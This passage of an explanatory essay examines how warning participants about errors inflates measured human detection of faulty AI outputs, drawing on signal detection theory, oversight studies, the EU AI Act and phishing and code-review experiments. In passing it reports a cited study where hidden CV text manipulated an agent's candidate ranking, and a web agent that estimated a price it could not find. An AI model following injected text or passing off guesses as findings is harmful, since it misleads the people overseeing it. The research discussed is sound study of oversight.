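# Forewarned Evaluators and the Overestimation of Human Oversight

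## What oversight studies measure and what their participants know

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. To measure how well this works, researchers usually give people a set of AI outputs, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they catch. Taking part in such a study can itself make people more watchful, so they may catch more than they would on an ordinary working day.

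Take two reviewers at an insurance company who each receive the same 100 claim summaries, all written by an AI system. Ten of the summaries contain a mistake. A researcher tells one reviewer that the batch contains faulty summaries and asks her to flag them. The other reviewer finds the batch in his queue on a Tuesday morning, along with everything else he has to clear by lunch, and nobody mentions mistakes. Suppose they produce these (invented) counts:

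| | Reviewer told of faults | Reviewer doing ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries flagged | 8 | 4 |
| Faulty summaries passed | 2 | 6 |
| Sound summaries flagged | 9 | 1 |
| Sound summaries passed | 81 | 89 |

The hit rate is the share of real errors that the overseer detects, here 80% for the warned reviewer and 40% for her colleague. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly flags, here 10% and about 1%, respectively. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all items that contain an error, here 10% for both. If someone inserted the ten mistakes on purpose, they are seeded errors. Their advantage is that the researcher knows how many there are, which is rarely true of errors in real work. Field performance, which the right-hand column represents, is how well overseers detect errors in their real work, with its real error rate and no study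 under way.

Hit rates mean little without false-alarm rates, because someone who flags all 100 summaries catches every mistake without helping anyone tell which summaries are faulty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors so that the test also penalizes needless suspicion. In the invented counts, the warned reviewer is hardly better than her colleague at telling faulty summaries from sound ones (her sensitivity). The main difference is that she needs less evidence to flag a summary (her criterion).

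*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. Of the 1,272 expert judgements, 312 (about one in four) involved a planted error. The experts gave low agreement scores to 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own rating in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% for correct ones. The experts look moderately good at catching errors if doubting a rating is enough, but close to useless if they have to act on that doubt.

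Formal definitions of oversight include intervention as well as detection. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. By "deliberate" they mean that an organisation has assigned people to the role and trained them for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A hit rate is a much narrower measure than either of these, but it is a sensible one to start with because people seldom correct an error they have not noticed.

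### Degrees of forewarning

Forewarning is anything that leads a participant to expect an error. An unwarned participant does the same task with no such reason to expect the error under study. Between the two lie several degrees, here in order of how much the reviewer learns:

1. No mention of errors. The reviewer gets the summaries and the job of approving them.
2. A general disclaimer, such as a line on the screen that AI can make mistakes.
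3. An instruction to look for one class of fault, say wrong dates, without a word on whether there are any.
4. A statement that faults are present in the batch.
5. Their number. A reviewer who knows that there are ten will keep looking after the ninth and can stop after the tenth.
6. Their place or time: the fault is in the payout figure, or it comes in the next five summaries.

The measured effects need not follow this order, because a disclaimer forewarns only the people who read it. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people worked with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that the researchers had tampered with. For example, text hidden in a CV influenced how one agent ranked job candidates. Some participants saw a single disclaimer at the start, others a small warning beside every reply, and others a dialog box that interrupted them when the agent produced something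 suspicious. The dialog box is at the far end of the scale because it reveals when the fault occurs. The single disclaimer is near the beginning, and only 24% of users noticed it.

Instructions can also give participants conflicting cues about whether to expect errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which participants first spent twenty minutes overseeing an automated system that corrected exams. Their instructions explained that university rules required a person to "identify possible errors made by the system". This asked participants to look for errors, but the word "possible" left open whether there were any. The instructions also said that organisations only use AI systems that are very good at their task, and that errors are therefore hard to detect. It is hard to guess what a participant would expect after reading both statements.

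### How expectation arises without a warning

Researchers who don't mention errors can still reveal what to look for through a study's recruitment text. In *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (2025), an online study of security alerts, the sample leaned towards technically proficient people. The researchers attributed this partly to the study's title, which contained the words "Cybersecurity Notifications". They were concerned about who signed up, but people who sign up for a study with that title also know roughly what to watch for.

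A consent form that says participants may see incorrect information from an AI system is a general disclaimer that they have to sign. Practice rounds can tell them more. Researchers reasonably want everyone to know how to flag an error, so they include one, and participants learn that errors occur and what they look like. Feedback after each item also lets a reviewer keep a running estimate of how many items are bad, because she learns whether she was right.

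Finding faults also makes people more suspicious. Someone who has found mistakes in the third, seventh and ninth summaries will read the tenth more warily than the first. *Are You Sure?* was carefully designed to avoid raising suspicion. A tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks, and the researchers waited until all the tasks were over to ask a neutral question about anything unusual. But each participant did three tasks, all of which contained an attack, so anyone who recognized the first attack had reason to be wary during the other two tasks.

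Participants are more likely to work out what a study is about when they are asked about it after each item. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) concerns web designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box for sharing personal data that comes already ticked. Twenty-two people did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight more. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulative design, but participants filled in a questionnaire about it after every task, so by the second task they could probably work out the subject. The researchers varied the order of tasks and conditions, which spreads any such learning evenly and protects the comparison between working alone and overseeing an agent. It does not correct the absolute rates of noticing manipulation, which may be too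 high in both conditions. It is unclear how much the questionnaire raised these rates, but it did not make everyone alert. When overseeing the agent, participants reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these routes. The researchers first had twelve employees of a large technology firm use a web agent called Magentic-UI much as they might at work, running several tasks at once. One task was to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead, and three of the participants noticed.

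The researchers again recruited twelve people for a second study. Eight had taken part in the first, so they had already used an agent that often made mistakes. This time the researchers told participants that their job was to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, and asked "Is the output correct?" after each task. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Participants recognised the wrong answers as wrong between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work.

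The second group did not visibly do far better than half, as one might expect them to have done if forewarning always produced a large gain. The comparison cannot settle much, because the tasks and displays differed between the two studies and the numbers are tiny. It does suggest that some errors are hard to find even for people looking for them. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable.

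### The difference between study and field

The quantity at issue is the hit rate in the study minus the hit rate in the field. For the insurance reviewers it is 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points. Forewarning is only one possible cause of such a gap, and it helps to split the difference in two:

study − field = (warned − unwarned) + (unwarned − field)

Here "warned" and "unwarned" refer to the hit rates of comparable people doing the same task, with the same faults, inside the study. An experiment that assigns warnings at random can measure the gap between these rates, but not how far unwarned participants differ from people at work, who may have less time, more experience, or a manager who will question them afterwards. Claims handlers who know their files and have to answer for their mistakes may well catch more faults than unwarned volunteers do, which could cancel some or all of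 the boost from a warning. Proving that warnings raise hit rates therefore doesn't prove that a particular study overstates what oversight achieves.

A warning inflates the result only if it leads participants to expect errors more than real overseers do. An inspector on a production line already expects faults because her job is to find them, so a warning would tell her nothing new. Leaving it out could even make the study less like her job. The overseers Gaube and colleagues have in mind, who have an assigned role and training, should be more like this inspector than like a member of the public.

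Many participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked mainly at the AI agent's final answer, or checked further only when something seemed unlikely. They wanted to do other things while the agent ran. One noticed that it was not using the official website, which undermined the task, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." A study that instructs casual users like these to judge whether each answer is correct gives them a job they do not normally have.

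A study can overestimate even the inspector's performance. She may know that faults occur and still expect very few of them. If one item in a thousand is faulty at her plant and one in four is faulty in the study, an hour of the study will teach her to expect more faults than she does at work. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so she may catch a larger share of faults in the study than at her plant.

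### Why the figure matters

Companies already build products around human approval. Magentic-UI asks the user to approve irreversible actions. In the tests for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Operator stopped to ask before creating an account or sharing a location. These pauses protect the user only if the user notices that something is wrong and refuses.

Legislators rely on human review too. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override the output and stop the system. For systems that identify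 people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The Act also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. This is in effect a standing general disclaimer, and if it works as intended, the fair comparison for a high-risk system is an overseer who knows in general that the AI can err, not one who suspects nothing. Some researchers question how effective it will be. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that by placing the duty on providers, the law fails to deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers in the field, goes further and calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve".

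The Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. Under an amendment the EU made in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market before these dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

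It is still undecided how compliance with human oversight requirements will be tested. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. An auditor could work through a checklist, asking, for example, whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI. Or researchers could have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect its faulty outputs. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation could satisfy every item even if its staff caught no errors. A trial would measure how often overseers detect faulty outputs, but they would most likely know they were being tested. Technical standards might eventually settle how to test compliance, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives their lateness as one reason for the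 postponement. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covered quality management.

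## Why expecting an error changes detection

Suppose a researcher tells an insurance reviewer that some of her AI-written summaries are faulty. The reviewer may now flag slightly odd summaries that she would otherwise have let through. She may read each summary to the end instead of skimming. She may also start checking quotations against the doctor's original letter, which had never occurred to her before. Any of these changes would raise her hit rate, but researchers can tell them apart by their different effects on false alarms and on the time she spends.

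### Needing less evidence

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they report one of them. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) describe its simplest version in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. Each item gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty items give more on average, but the amount varies within both kinds, so a sound but clumsily worded summary can look worse than a faulty one that reads smoothly. The evidence from each kind follows a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and flags every item whose evidence exceeds it.

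Sensitivity, or d-prime (written d′), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The "equal-variance" form of the theory assumes that both curves are equally wide. With zero halfway between the peaks and the criterion at c:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A lower criterion raises both rates. Researchers can also work backwards from the rates they observe, using z for the inverse of Φ:

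d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the two invented reviewers in the previous section, d′ is 2.1 for the one who knew about the faults and 2.0 for her colleague, but their criteria are far apart, at 0.22 and 1.27. His figures depend on a single false alarm, and if he had made none, z would have been infinite. A standard correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends for tests with few errors, adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty items, and does the same for false alarms and sound items. With this correction the two sensitivities are 2.0 and 1.9, which are still close.

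The same arithmetic gives a clearer contrast in EduPanel between doubting a rating and acting on the doubt. The d′ is about 1.1 for the experts' agreement scores but only about 0.15 for changes to their own ratings.

Where should a reviewer put her criterion? Assume that correct decisions cost nothing, that a miss has one cost and that a false alarm has another. Having seen the evidence, she should flag the item if passing it has the higher expected cost:

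P(faulty, given the evidence) × cost of a miss > P(sound, given the evidence) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is faulty are the odds before she looked, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio. Here p is the prevalence of errors, and the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier this evidence is to come from a faulty item than from a sound one. Rearranged, the rule is to flag the item when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

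β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The general formula that Maniscalco and colleagues derive also allows for rewards for correct answers, and reduces to this one when those are zero. On the line of evidence, the best criterion is c = ln(β)/d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, it gives these results:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | β | Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
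|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | same as a false alarm | 19 | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | same as a false alarm | 99 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

If missing a faulty item and flagging a sound one are equally bad, the best policy here produces a hit rate of only 10%, even though that looks like negligence. Out of 1,000 items at 1% prevalence, this reviewer catches one of the ten faulty items and wrongly flags an average of 0.5 sound ones, for about 9.5 mistakes in all. With the criterion that suits 50% prevalence, she would catch eight of the ten but wrongly flag about 157 sound items.

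The last row shows how high stakes can offset rarity. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio cancels the 99-to-1 odds against an error, and β is 1 again. The 157 false alarms are then worth accepting, because the total loss for the batch is about 314 units with the low criterion and 894 with the high one, where one false alarm counts as one unit.

Forewarning can change both parts of the formula. The best criterion depends on the real prevalence, but a reviewer can only use her estimate of it. If she assumes that 1% of items are faulty, she will catch about 10% of the faults even in a study where half the items are faulty, at least until she finds enough of them to revise her estimate. If the researcher tells her at the start that half are faulty, her hit rate rises to 84% without any improvement in her ability. Taking part in a study may also change the consequences of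 misses and false alarms. A participant knows that the researcher is counting her misses, and her false alarms don't delay anyone's insurance payment.

Expectation matters most for errors that are hard to see. Because c is ln(β) divided by d′, a reviewer with little evidence should rely more on the base rate. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 5% lowers the hit rate at the optimal criterion from 93% to 70% for conspicuous errors (d′ = 3) and from 69% to under 1% for subtle ones (d′ = 1).

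If a warning only lowers the reviewer's criterion, hits and false alarms should both rise, sensitivity should stay the same, and the reviewer need not spend longer on the task.

### Searching for longer

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer takes in the whole item before deciding. With a long document, she may never reach the faulty part. In *The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli*, Peltier, Guillory and colleagues call this a selection error, because the observer stops before inspecting the target. In an identification error, the observer inspects the target but judges it harmless. A lower criterion helps only with identification errors.

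*Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes deciding when to stop searching as a trade-off between the time saved by not looking everywhere and the risk of missing the target. If 1% of twenty-line summaries contain one fault, and it is equally likely to be in any line, the first line has a one in 2,000 chance of being faulty. If half of the summaries contain one, the chance is one in 40. A minute's reading is much more likely to find a fault in the second case, so a reviewer who believes a warning has good reason to search for longer.

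Suppose an unwarned reviewer reads eight of a summary's twenty lines and recognises the fault 90% of the time when she reads the faulty line. Her hit rate is 8/20 × 90%, or 36%. After a warning, she reads sixteen lines and her hit rate doubles to 72%. If she wrongly objects to one sound line in 200, reading more lines also raises her false-alarm rate for whole summaries from about 4% to 8%. She spends twice as long on sound summaries, but the increase is smaller for faulty ones because she can stop once she finds the fault.

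Her sensitivity also appears to improve. Her d′, calculated from whole summaries, rises from about 1.4 to 2.0, although she judges each line exactly as before. A rise in measured sensitivity after a warning may therefore come only from reading more. This gain is useful, but it will probably disappear at work if nobody has time to read sixteen lines.

It is less clear how people set their stopping point. Many models assume that they adjust it when they learn that they have missed a target, but outside the laboratory they often don't find out. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, proposed that people rely on how long they take to find the targets they do find. To test this, they tracked participants' eyes and, at a chosen moment, added a target near where the participant was looking. The average detection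 time affected when participants gave up on displays without a target, but the variability of detection times did not.

If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, participants who find a study's glaring errors within seconds may learn to stop early and miss the subtle ones. Forewarning participants with obvious errors would then make the study understate what people can catch.

Some oversight has no such stopping point. A person watching a live feed of an AI agent's actions does not finish one item and move on to the next. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied continuous monitoring of moving displays for this reason, and concluded that early quitting does not explain why people miss rare targets in that setting. A warning might still make such an overseer look at the screen more often, but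 the idea that it prolongs the search fits document review better.

### Looking for something new

A reviewer can't catch some errors just by reading the text, however suspicious she is. If a summary of a doctor's letter quotes a sentence the doctor never wrote, the summary may look fine, and she has to check the quotation against the letter. Whether she does depends on whether it has occurred to her that a quotation might be false.

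A simple mixture model describes this:

unwarned hit rate = probability of looking for that class of fault × hit rate when looking

Suppose that 25% of unwarned reviewers check quotations against the letters, and that those who check find 80% of the false ones. The unwarned hit rate is 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%. If the researcher adds "Please check all quotations" to the instructions and 95% of reviewers comply, the hit rate rises to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. Both rates are calculated as if reviewers who don't check never find a false quotation. If they found 10% of them, the unwarned hit rate would be 27.5%.

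False alarms should increase only for the kind of fault the warning describes, as when a reviewer objects to a quotation that differs from the letter by a comma. Review time should increase by the time it takes to open and read the letters. A warning about a different kind of fault may not help at all. Someone asked to look for wrong dates has no new reason to check quotations, and may check fewer of them because checking dates takes up her time. For the same reason, a general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes may do little to help reviewers find faults that require a particular check, even if they all read and believe it.

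The class of fault can be abstract. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to detecting unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An overseer might check every credit decision for accuracy but never compare the decisions for men with those for women. She could then miss a consistent bias even if she needed very little evidence to call a single decision wrong.

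An experiment with doctors shows that people can resist individual errors without noticing that a system has broken down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students, over a third of them students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96%, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also did not match the sound.

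The participants still classified 58% of the last ten recordings correctly, which they could do only by disagreeing with the AI. But only 12.5% reported afterwards that they had noticed it becoming less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5%. Perhaps many participants treated each disagreement as a separate hard case and did not consider that the system might be failing until the researchers asked.

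Another possible explanation is that a direct question makes people more likely to say yes. The experiment had no group whose AI stayed reliable, so there is no false-alarm rate to check this against. The researchers also suggest that the quoted accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves, since their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI. No group was warned in advance, so the experiment cannot show how much a warning would have helped.

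### Telling the mechanisms apart

A study that reports hit rates but not false alarms cannot show whether a warning made participants better at finding errors or only more suspicious. For example, a warning might raise the hit rate from 32% to 84%. If false alarms rose from 0.7% to 16% at the same time, the reviewers' sensitivity stayed at 2 and they merely flagged more items. If false alarms stayed at 0.7%, sensitivity rose from 2 to about 3.5, a very large improvement. The same problem arises when every item in a study is faulty, because there are no correct items for participants to flag by mistake.

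Asking for a graded rating ("how sure are you that this is faulty?") gives more information than asking for a yes or no. The researcher can plot hits against false alarms at each level of confidence to produce an ROC curve. Lowering the criterion for calling something faulty moves people along the same curve, while reading more of the document or making a check they used to skip should move them to a higher curve.

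Both of those can raise measured sensitivity, so researchers need a record of what people did to tell them apart. In the insurance example, they could log how far down each summary a reviewer scrolled and whether she opened the letter. They could also seed two kinds of fault, such as false quotations and wrong dates, and warn reviewers only about the quotations. If reviewers then caught more false quotations but no more wrong dates, that would suggest the warning gave them something new to look for. If they only became more suspicious or read further, they should catch more of both.

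The spread of scores across people can also show whether some people check quotations and others don't. Suppose each person reads ten false quotations. If everyone has a 20% chance of catching each one, most people will find between zero and four, and about 11% will find none. If instead a quarter of the group always check quotations and the rest never do, three-quarters will find none and the others will find about eight. The average is two in both groups. The spread distinguishes these groups only if each person is consistent about checking. If everyone checks a random quarter of the quotations, the scores will look like those of the first group.

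Response times are harder to interpret. Quick approvals combined with many misses may have a cause other than early quitting. *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* reports two experiments in which a conspicuous irrelevant object made people miss more targets and answer "absent" faster. When the object shared a feature with the target, they answered "absent" more slowly and, in one experiment, missed fewer targets. The paper attributes these results to how evidence builds up towards a decision of "present" or "absent", rather than to a change in how soon people are willing to quit.

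Researchers can partly control how long people search by fixing the viewing time. Peltier and colleagues showed every display for seven seconds, and people still missed more targets when these were rare. But participants could have stopped looking before the time was up. Peltier and colleagues also suspected that some hits were guesses from people who had not located the target. Oversight studies can address this problem by asking reviewers to mark the faulty passage, because a reviewer who flags a faulty summary over a sound sentence has not caught the error.

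### How far real people follow the formulas

The hit rates of 84%, 32% and 10% are those of an ideal observer who knows the prevalence, how harmful each kind of error is and her own sensitivity, and sets her criterion accordingly. Actual reviewers have to guess at all three. Their employers seldom tell them how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, and the blame reviewers expect for a mistake may have little to do with the harm it does.

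People tend to adjust in the right direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications on visual search and found that people require more evidence when targets are rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* adds that reward reduces the effect of rarity, much as the cost ratio in the formula suggests.

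But the size of the shift also depends on feedback, which the formula leaves out. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. An ideal observer who already knew the prevalence would gain nothing from this feedback. Without it, the direction of the shift can even reverse. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found more false alarms when targets were rarer, and no reliable change in misses. He suggests that people who see few targets and get no feedback may suspect that they are missing some. Many overseers of AI are in that position, since they learn of a missed error late or not at all, so they may be less lax than the ideal observer.

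The formulas are still useful for judging how large an effect could be. For an error that a reviewer has to think of, reach and then recognise, the three probabilities multiply. The invented unwarned figures above, with a hit rate of 32% once the reviewer reaches the fault, give 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.32, or about 3%. The warned figures give 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.84, or 64%. Less extreme inputs would shrink that gap to almost nothing, and few workplaces have measured any of these probabilities. The model therefore cannot predict a field rate, and the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments that warn some people and not others.

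## Experiments that vary whether reviewers are warned

The most direct way to test the effect of a warning is to give two groups the same material and warn only one of them. Researchers have done this with emails, computer code and videos. Participants had to notice what was wrong with something another person had made or sent, which is similar to overseeing an AI system, though not the same task.

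### Phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a bank, an employer or another trusted sender so that the recipient will click on a link or give away a password. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to play a fictitious person and deal with 50 emails, some genuine and some phishing. They told half the participants that the study tested whether people could recognise phishing, while the other half thought it was about managing email. The informed participants handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

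This could have been mere suspicion, and an earlier study gave some reason to expect that. In *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007) gave 40 people questions from existing phishing quizzes, in which between 25% and 100% of the web pages were fraudulent. The number of pages people called fraudulent was unrelated to the number that were. After standard anti-phishing education, the same people took a second quiz and called many more pages fraudulent, again regardless of how many were. The education apparently made them more worried but no better at identifying fraudulent pages.

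In *Think Before You Click*, a thesis on why people fall for phishing, Lillie (2017) explains that Parsons and colleagues were testing a prediction from earlier work that people who know they are in a phishing study will lean towards answering "phishing". Parsons and colleagues found no such lean, but the informed participants were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones.

Parsons and colleagues found that the warning raised sensitivity itself, which makes the results of a forewarned study harder to correct. If warnings only lowered people's criterion, a researcher could report false alarms along with hits, calculate the sensitivity, and assume that unwarned people have the same sensitivity with a stricter criterion. But if a warning also raises sensitivity, an oversight study that carefully reports its false alarms can still overstate how well people at work distinguish good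 output from bad.

The extra time the informed participants took may help explain why they did better. Parsons and colleagues think they screened the emails more diligently, which could mean that they searched for longer or made checks that had not occurred to the others. Both take time that people at work may not have.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because everyone in the study by Anandpara and colleagues already knew that they were taking a phishing test, so the education came on top of a warning. Perhaps that knowledge had already made people as careful as they were going to be, and the education could only make them more suspicious. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* provides similar evidence from its first experiment, which varied whether people were told what share of the emails were phishing. Participants behaved cautiously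 but were not very good at detecting phishing, and the pattern of results was much the same with and without the notice. Being asked to decide whether an email is phishing already gives people the most important part of the warning.

In *The design of phishing studies*, a later paper on the same 117 people, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) cautioned that results may not represent real users when a study directly asks people to identify phishing, because real users are seldom reminded of the risk. Some employers test staff without this reminder by sending them fake phishing emails unannounced. The researchers also found that performance differed greatly between types of sender, and advised caution about results from a handful of emails. The same caution should apply to estimates of a warning's effect, which may be large for one kind of fault and negligible for another.

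### Security flaws in code

Before new code becomes part of a program, another developer usually reads it and comments on it. This process, called code review, is probably the closest everyday equivalent of checking an AI system's output. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them software engineers, review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The code wrote sensitive user data to a log file whenever a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break quickly.

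The invitation did not mention security. After random assignment, one group simply reviewed the code. A second group read that the researchers were interested in security issues, along with a definition of a software vulnerability. Two more groups received this instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a tailored one with seven questions, all relevant to the code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

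| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A single instruction raised the hit rate by about 40 percentage points for each flaw. The groups were small, so the true gain for the weak algorithm could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 points, but the effect is hard to dismiss. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the link finished, which could distort the comparison if the instructions affected who dropped out. The remaining groups did not differ significantly in experience.

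Braz and colleagues report that instructed developers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but the eight is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found at least one flaw roughly tripled, from 24% to 72%. Of the 33 uninstructed reviewers, 8 found at least one flaw and 25 found none, so the odds were 0.32. Of the 117 reviewers in the other three groups, 84 found at least one and 33 found none, so the odds were 2.55, about eight times as high.

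The checklists added almost nothing to hit rates, even though the tailored one gave a much stronger warning than a general instruction to look for security issues. Its questions covered the very things that were wrong. Most reviewers who missed the weak algorithm despite having a checklist blamed a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and decided that "it was a good choice", and a more precise warning can't help with that kind of mistake.

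The most common reason uninstructed reviewers gave for missing the logging flaw was that they had been focusing on something other than security (nine mentions). The group given only the security instruction mentioned this once. Longer reviews were more likely to find the flaw, but the instruction still had a large effect after Braz and colleagues adjusted for time, which suggests that reviewers were looking for something new and not just reading for longer. The experiment counted only the planted flaws that reviewers found, so it cannot show whether the instruction also led them to criticise sound code.

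The mixture model, in which the unwarned hit rate is the chance of looking for a fault times the hit rate when looking, gives a rough idea of how many uninstructed reviewers had security in mind. Suppose that the instruction made everyone look. The rates when looking are then 46% for the logging flaw and 61% for the weak algorithm. Dividing the uninstructed rates by these gives:

- logging flaw: 3% / 46% = about 7% looking
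- weak algorithm: 21% / 61% = about 35% looking

The same 33 people read the same code, so the two answers should agree if "looking for security problems" were one state of mind. Chance may explain some of the gap, because the first figure depends on a single reviewer. People may also spot MD5 without looking for anything, and one uninstructed reviewer called it "very obvious". If only 7% were looking for security problems, about 18% of the others must have recognised MD5 in passing to produce the observed 21%, which is quite believable. The simplest form of the model assumes that nobody does this.

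It also assumes that people who look of their own accord are no better at finding flaws than people who look because a researcher asked. That is doubtful. The one uninstructed reviewer who found the logging flaw worked at a bank and explained that the company sent round warning emails about exactly this kind of logging. If all such self-starters always found the flaw, the shares looking would be just 3% and 21%. (This reviewer was arguably not unwarned at all. The employer had done the forewarning.)

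Reviewers who are looking for flaws also differ in how likely they are to find them. From the published totals, 43 of the 117 instructed reviewers must have found both flaws, compared with about 34 if finding one had no bearing on finding the other. Evidently only some reviewers knew what to look for, so the 46% and 61% are averages over those who did and those who didn't.

### Telling reviewers after they have missed a flaw

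An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), gave the warning only after a first review. It first asked 146 people to review code for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. Eighty of them received code with an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 received code that accepted a number without checking its range, so that a user could gain by entering a negative one, and 14 (21%) found that flaw.

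The researchers then asked some questions about security, told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. The other 60 still didn't find the flaw, even though they knew there was one.

Braz and colleagues asked the reviewers who found the injection flaw on the second attempt what had changed. They usually said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A few had noticed the flaw the first time but weren't sure it was a problem until the warning. The first answer fits the idea that a warning makes reviewers look for something new, while the second describes a change in their criterion for what counts as a problem, so the same warning can have either effect, depending on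 the person.

No group took a second look without a warning, so rereading alone may account for some of what the second review found. The code also contained an ordinary bug that 70 people had missed the first time, and nobody reported it in the second review, which suggests that rereading alone did not turn up much. This isn't a proper control, because the researchers had just told these people to look for a security flaw and they may have ignored everything else.

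The possible gain from a warning also depends heavily on the fault. Most developers already watch for SQL injection. One said, "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection". Since 65% found it unprompted, a warning could add at most 35 points, and it added 16. The unchecked number left far more room for improvement, but the warning added only 11 points because most people could not find that flaw even when they tried. The large gains in the 2022 experiment came from flaws between these extremes, which many reviewers could recognise but few thought to look for.

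### Writing secure code when nobody asks for it

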